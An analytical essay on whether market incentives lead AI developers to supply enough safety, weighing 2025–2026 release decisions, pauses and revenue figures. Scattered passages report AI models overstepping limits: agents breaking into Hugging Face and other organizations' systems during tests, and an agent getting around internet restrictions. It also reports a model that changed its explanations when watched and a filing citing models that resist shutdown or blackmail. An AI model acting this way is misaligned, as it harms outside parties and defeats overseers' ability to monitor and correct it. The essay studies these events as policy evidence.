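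Most of the benefit in the example therefore comes from learning. The same calculation would even support releasing cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, since they would cause 5,000 additional deaths in the first five years and save 45,000 lives in the next five. Anyone who uses the argument needs good evidence about how fast a system will improve, and the developer has most of that evidence and the most to gain from an optimistic forecast.

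The argument suits cars because human drivers provide a standard for comparison and because a single crash kills few people. Many uses of general-purpose AI have no such standard. A delay may still cause deaths, for example by holding back medical research, but the risk of delay is harder to weigh against the risk of release.

### The five premises in eight cases

The table compares all seven historical cases with general-purpose AI. The first four rows describe each industry before the main change in its rules.

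| Case | Safety rules in force | Buyers pay for safety | Buyers can observe it | Cost of harm returns | Competition does not reward haste | Mistakes can be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Few and weak | Probably held | Failed | Failed | Partly failed | Partly held |
| Medicines in 1937 | Few | Held | Failed | Mostly failed | Unclear | Partly held |
| Cars before 1966 | Few | Partly failed | Failed | Mostly failed | Mostly held | Partly held |
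| Software | Few | Partly failed | Failed | Mostly failed | Failed | Partly held |
| Airlines and aircraft | Strict | Held | Mostly failed | Partly held for airlines, held for Boeing | Mostly held for airlines, failed for the 737 MAX | Mostly held, through regulators |
| Insured boilers and labeled electrical products | Few at first | Held | Held, through inspectors and labels | Mostly held, through insurers | Mostly held | Mostly held |
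| Driverless taxis | Moderate, varying by state | Partly held | Partly held, through crash reports | Mostly held | Mixed | Mostly held |
| General-purpose AI | Few, but growing | Held for harm to buyers, weak for harm to others | Held for common faults, failed for rare ones | Partly held for harm that victims can trace, failed for catastrophes | Uncertain | Held for most faults in hosted models, failed for published weights and catastrophes |

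Safety paid where somebody with money or legal power could count the failures and act on them. Insurers counted explosions and fires, and investigators and regulators counted crashes. Steamboats and factories used similar boilers, but the factories' inspectors worked for a company that lost money when a boiler exploded. Ordinary customers rarely did much to make safety pay, although car buyers eventually paid for airbags.

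Markets can improve safety before regulation requires it. Boiler insurers prevented explosions decades before most states had a boiler code. But regulation and market incentives can also fail together. Boeing had a regulator, a reputation to protect and billions of dollars at stake, and still sold an aircraft with a fatal flaw.

General-purpose AI resembles the insured boilers when it makes frequent mistakes that cost a business money, and the steamboats when its failures are rare, their causes are poorly understood and the company can't pay for the damage.

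## What AI developers' release decisions since 2025 show

Frontier developers have faced many difficult release decisions since 2025. Their choices allow a rough test of the claim that markets will find the right level of safety, because each view of that claim predicts different behavior.

| Situation | If the market claim holds | If markets supply too little safety |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's system harms outsiders | The developer loses customers and investors | Customers still choose by price and capability |
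| A developer finds that a new model is dangerous | It holds the model back even if nobody forces it to | It releases the model, or waits only because it fears regulation or harm to its own customers |
| Rivals don't match a developer's safety commitment | The developer keeps the commitment, because buyers value it | The developer weakens the commitment |
| A precaution takes a lot of time | The developer takes it alone | The developer takes it only if its rivals do |

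A developer could match every prediction in the middle column and still release its models too early, because outsiders can't measure the remaining risk. The record can show which way the market pushes developers, but not whether it pushes them far enough.

### Shorter tests and weaker pledges

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from several months to a few days. One of these people said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

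A faster test is a problem only if it misses more unsafe systems. In the release model, a system with a 20% risk of being unsafe still has about a 5% risk after passing a test that catches four in five unsafe systems. If a faster test caught only half of them, the remaining risk would be about 11%.

That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. A new clause allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment and to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

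The clause can be justified on grounds other than profit. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm if criminals had no alternative, but four in five of them would switch to a rival's unprotected model. The safeguard would then prevent only $1 million of harm, and if it cost honest customers more than that, society would be better off without it. But a developer that expected stronger safeguards to attract customers would have little need for such a clause.

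Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its responsible scaling policy, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

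The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which may do more good than a pledge Anthropic would have struggled to keep. But although Anthropic has promoted the idea of a race to the top, its rivals did not match its most expensive promise.

Some OpenAI employees describe similar pressure. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two of them told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper relied on internal messages and anonymous workers.

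David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's products, gave a similar account when he resigned. According to a report in the Russian newspaper MK, *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), he wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next and couldn't take the care he thought necessary. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of backup. People who resign or leak messages are more critical than the average employee, but in both accounts the problem was the launch schedule, which a race between developers would be expected to speed up.

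### Products that developers held back

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos is the best-known case of restraint. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organizations, because its ability to find weaknesses in software would also have helped criminals. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June.

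This sacrifice doesn't clearly support the claim that markets will find the right level of safety. If Anthropic lost sales by being cautious, its decision reflects its managers' values more than market incentives. If caution was instead profitable, for example because it impressed business customers, then the market rewarded it, but Anthropic gave up less than Amodei suggests.

Anthropic's sales show no sign of a heavy penalty. They reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Nearly 12,000 organizations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000. But much of the growth came from the use of its AI to write software and handle office work, where customers have good reason to care mainly about reliability.

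The US Defense Department, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on military use of its models. It labeled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier. Government purchasing can protect third parties when officials demand safeguards, but in this case they demanded fewer.

OpenAI withheld some of a model's capabilities instead of the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities. Few honest customers need those capabilities, so the restriction probably cost OpenAI few sales, and both views predict that developers will take cheap precautions.

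Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases in one of OpenAI's tests of how models use computers, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and it began to recognize when researchers were watching and to change its explanations. Few customers will notice that a model has become harder to check, though they may notice that it misbehaves less often.

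Developers also interrupted training after their own systems misbehaved. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

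On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. No regulator had ordered the halt, so this is the best single case for the claim that markets will find the right level of safety. But a model that exceeds its instructions endangers customers as well as outsiders, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason not to sell it. The delay was also short. By November 19, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, at most about seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due.

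### What the Hugging Face attack cost OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and nobody there knew about it for several days. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' actions. The attack harmed another company and attracted worldwide attention, and OpenAI admitted responsibility, so customers who wanted to punish a dangerous developer knew which one was responsible.

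The sales figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended to a full year.

| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to September | $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter | Unnamed source |
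| Anthropic, July to September | About $17 billion, about 47% more than in the previous quarter | The company's own figure |
| OpenAI, annualized, end of September | About $50 billion, or $70 billion in another report | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, annualized, end of November | About $50 billion | Unconfirmed press report |

The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. The $70 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the quarterly one because it implies sales of about $5.8 billion in September, which would leave only $4.2 billion for July and August together.

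If the attack drove customers away, new sales more than made up for them. But a loss is hard to see when sales are growing fast. If the attack cost OpenAI a tenth of its sales, the quarter would have brought in $11.1 billion without it, and growth would have been roughly 65%. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively, which may have kept some customers from leaving.

OpenAI's sales then appear to have stalled. Annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. At the previous quarter's pace, it would have reached about $65 billion. Quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. On these figures, OpenAI's sales grew quickly after the attack and stopped growing after it shelved a dangerous model, the opposite of what the market claim predicts. But other causes are plausible. Anthropic had released a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September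 22, and some businesses may have taken months to react to the attack.

Customers also had no obviously safer company to turn to. KTVU lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Google disclosed its cases in September, four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Klein and Leffler's model depends on the threat of losing customers, which is weaker when a firm's main competitors have had the same kind of accident.

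Investors continued to support OpenAI. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, although Bloomberg had reported in September that it was seeking about $1.4 trillion. Weaker sales could explain the shortfall from that target as easily as the attack could. Investors have unusual power over OpenAI because it spends far more than it earns. Gulf News reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third.

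Insurers had begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies months before the attack, so those exclusions can't be a response to it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, but that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

The time OpenAI gave up for safety is easier to see than any extra money it spent. It gave up two weeks of some training in August and delayed its largest run, at a time when a few months can separate the leading companies. The attack therefore made OpenAI more careful, though there is little sign that its customers demanded this.

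Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared reputation weakens each developer's incentive to prevent accidents, because its rivals bear part of the loss. If a careless developer with 30% of the market caused an accident that cost the industry $10 billion in sales, spread in proportion to market share, it would lose $3 billion and its rivals would lose $7 billion. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want common safety standards.

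### Slowing down alone or together

Developers have been more willing to call for a slowdown than to slow down themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in frontier AI. In the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same.

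In a September essay, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Employees of frontier developers also published an open letter about the pace of development. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October prospectus that it would accept evaluators even if no other company did, but would otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its approach might not fully reduce the risks if other developers didn't adopt similar measures.

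Anthropic went further on November 30, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches human values and intentions. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

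The delay is modest compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working twice as fast would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if it lost six weeks.

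Outsiders also can't verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches raises this objection but believes some delay took place, because the company had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on November 19, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests only that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious cost. It doesn't show that they rewarded caution, because those who had read the prospectus already knew about much of the delay, and the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

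Other joint efforts have focused on oversight and measurement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of these measures directly limits how fast a company may move.

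In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity and suggested that the industry use such figures to measure its pace, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies could use perplexity to compare their progress, but it would miss improvements from later stages of training. OpenAI had also agreed to admit some embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

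These developers have mostly taken precautions on their own when doing so delayed them little, and asked for common rules when the delay would be longer. The race models predict this behavior, although Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial exception.

Amodei describes a competitive pressure that comes from employees rather than customers. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. The five premises leave out this mechanism, which may be important because skilled researchers are scarce and understand the risks better than most buyers do. Mowshowitz worries that some applicants may praise a practice only to fit in, which would mislead rivals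 about its importance.

Employees worried about safety also need a better employer to move to. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" and left before his Anthropic stock options vested. In the November essay, Amodei also asks for regulation and rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety.

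### Whom a common pace would benefit

Critics suspect that established developers want a slower pace because cheaper rivals are catching up. In Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing "very suspicious", since Chinese models with published weights are undercutting American companies on price. In a September report, Mozilla put the open models just over four months behind the leading closed ones. Von Thun and Loke both also think the companies' safety worries are genuine.

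Amodei's proposed waiting period would partly work against his own company. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the leaders by its full length but not their followers, it would use up about half to three quarters of a four-month lead. But the leaders could continue their research with older models during the wait. Amodei also supports bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would slow some of the followers. The combination could both make AI safer and protect the incumbents.

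Companies' positions on open models don't always follow their obvious commercial interests. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a July letter in which Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta urged the US government not to ban models with published weights. OpenAI and Google signed later, although such models compete with theirs, and Anthropic did not sign. Yet Tom's Hardware cites a July report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open models.

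This dispute affects how strongly the companies' requests for rules suggest a market failure. The market is failing if a developer wants a common pace because it would lose too much by waiting alone. But a developer trying to hold off cheaper competitors would make the same request even if the market were working well.

### Other motives for caution

Fear of the government could explain many of the same decisions. In June 2026 a US directive suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of the company's models late that month, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast (*Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). So OpenAI had seen officials stop a product at short notice before its own agents attacked Hugging Face. But political pressure also favors speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills,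 2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI down, and CNA reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash".

The beliefs of Anthropic's founders are another possible cause of the six-week delay. Mowshowitz explains that the founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can therefore delay a model even if every other shareholder objects. If their beliefs explain the delay, the market merely allowed it, and a company with different owners might not do the same.

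Planning to sell shares can push a company to move faster or to be more careful. Mills argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that investors may punish Anthropic if a rival releases a stronger product first. But a company preparing to list also has a strong reason to avoid a scandal. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft prospectus, so its pauses in August came while it was preparing to sell shares.

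A stock market listing also forces a company to be more open about danger. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's filing mentions models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people. OpenAI decided not to list in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the company wanted to prioritize safety. Its large losses would have been another reason to wait.

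A shortage of computing power can also look like caution. Anthropic's quarterly sales grew almost fifteenfold in the year to June 2026, so it may have had too few chips to offer an expensive new model to everyone. Postponing a training run would also free chips for paying customers. Anthropic cited safety in both cases, and outsiders can't easily tell how much computing capacity mattered.

### Which events separate the two views

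An event helps decide between the two views only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Suppose you are 50% confident in the market claim, and you think a developer would be 80% likely to shelve a disobedient model if the claim is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. If a developer then does so, your confidence should rise to only 57%. Suppose you also think a developer would be 20% likely to drop an expensive safety pledge if the claim is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. If that happens too, your confidence should fall to about 31%.

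These probabilities are imaginary, but the table applies the same reasoning to the main events.

| Event | Which view it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause about rivals' safeguards | Markets supply too little safety | A safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can use another model |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause | Markets supply too little safety | The pledge may have been badly designed |
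| OpenAI's sales growth after the Hugging Face attack | Markets supply too little safety, but weakly | Prices fell, and rivals had similar accidents |
| Requests for a common pace | Markets supply too little safety, but weakly | A common pace could protect incumbents |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The market claim, for harm to customers | OpenAI also faced political pressure |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos | Either | The founders' beliefs or a shortage of chips could explain it |
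| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | Either | The restriction cost little |
| Training pauses in August and September | Either | They followed public accidents and official attention |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Either | The founders control the company, and outsiders can't check the dates |

Most of the events that support the claim that markets will find the right level of safety involve dangers that customers also face, while most of those that count against it involve dangers to other people or precautions that would let a rival get ahead. None of the events involved large numbers of customers leaving a more capable developer for a safer one after the more capable one had harmed people who weren't its customers. Such a shift would be much stronger evidence for the claim than any developer's own restraint.
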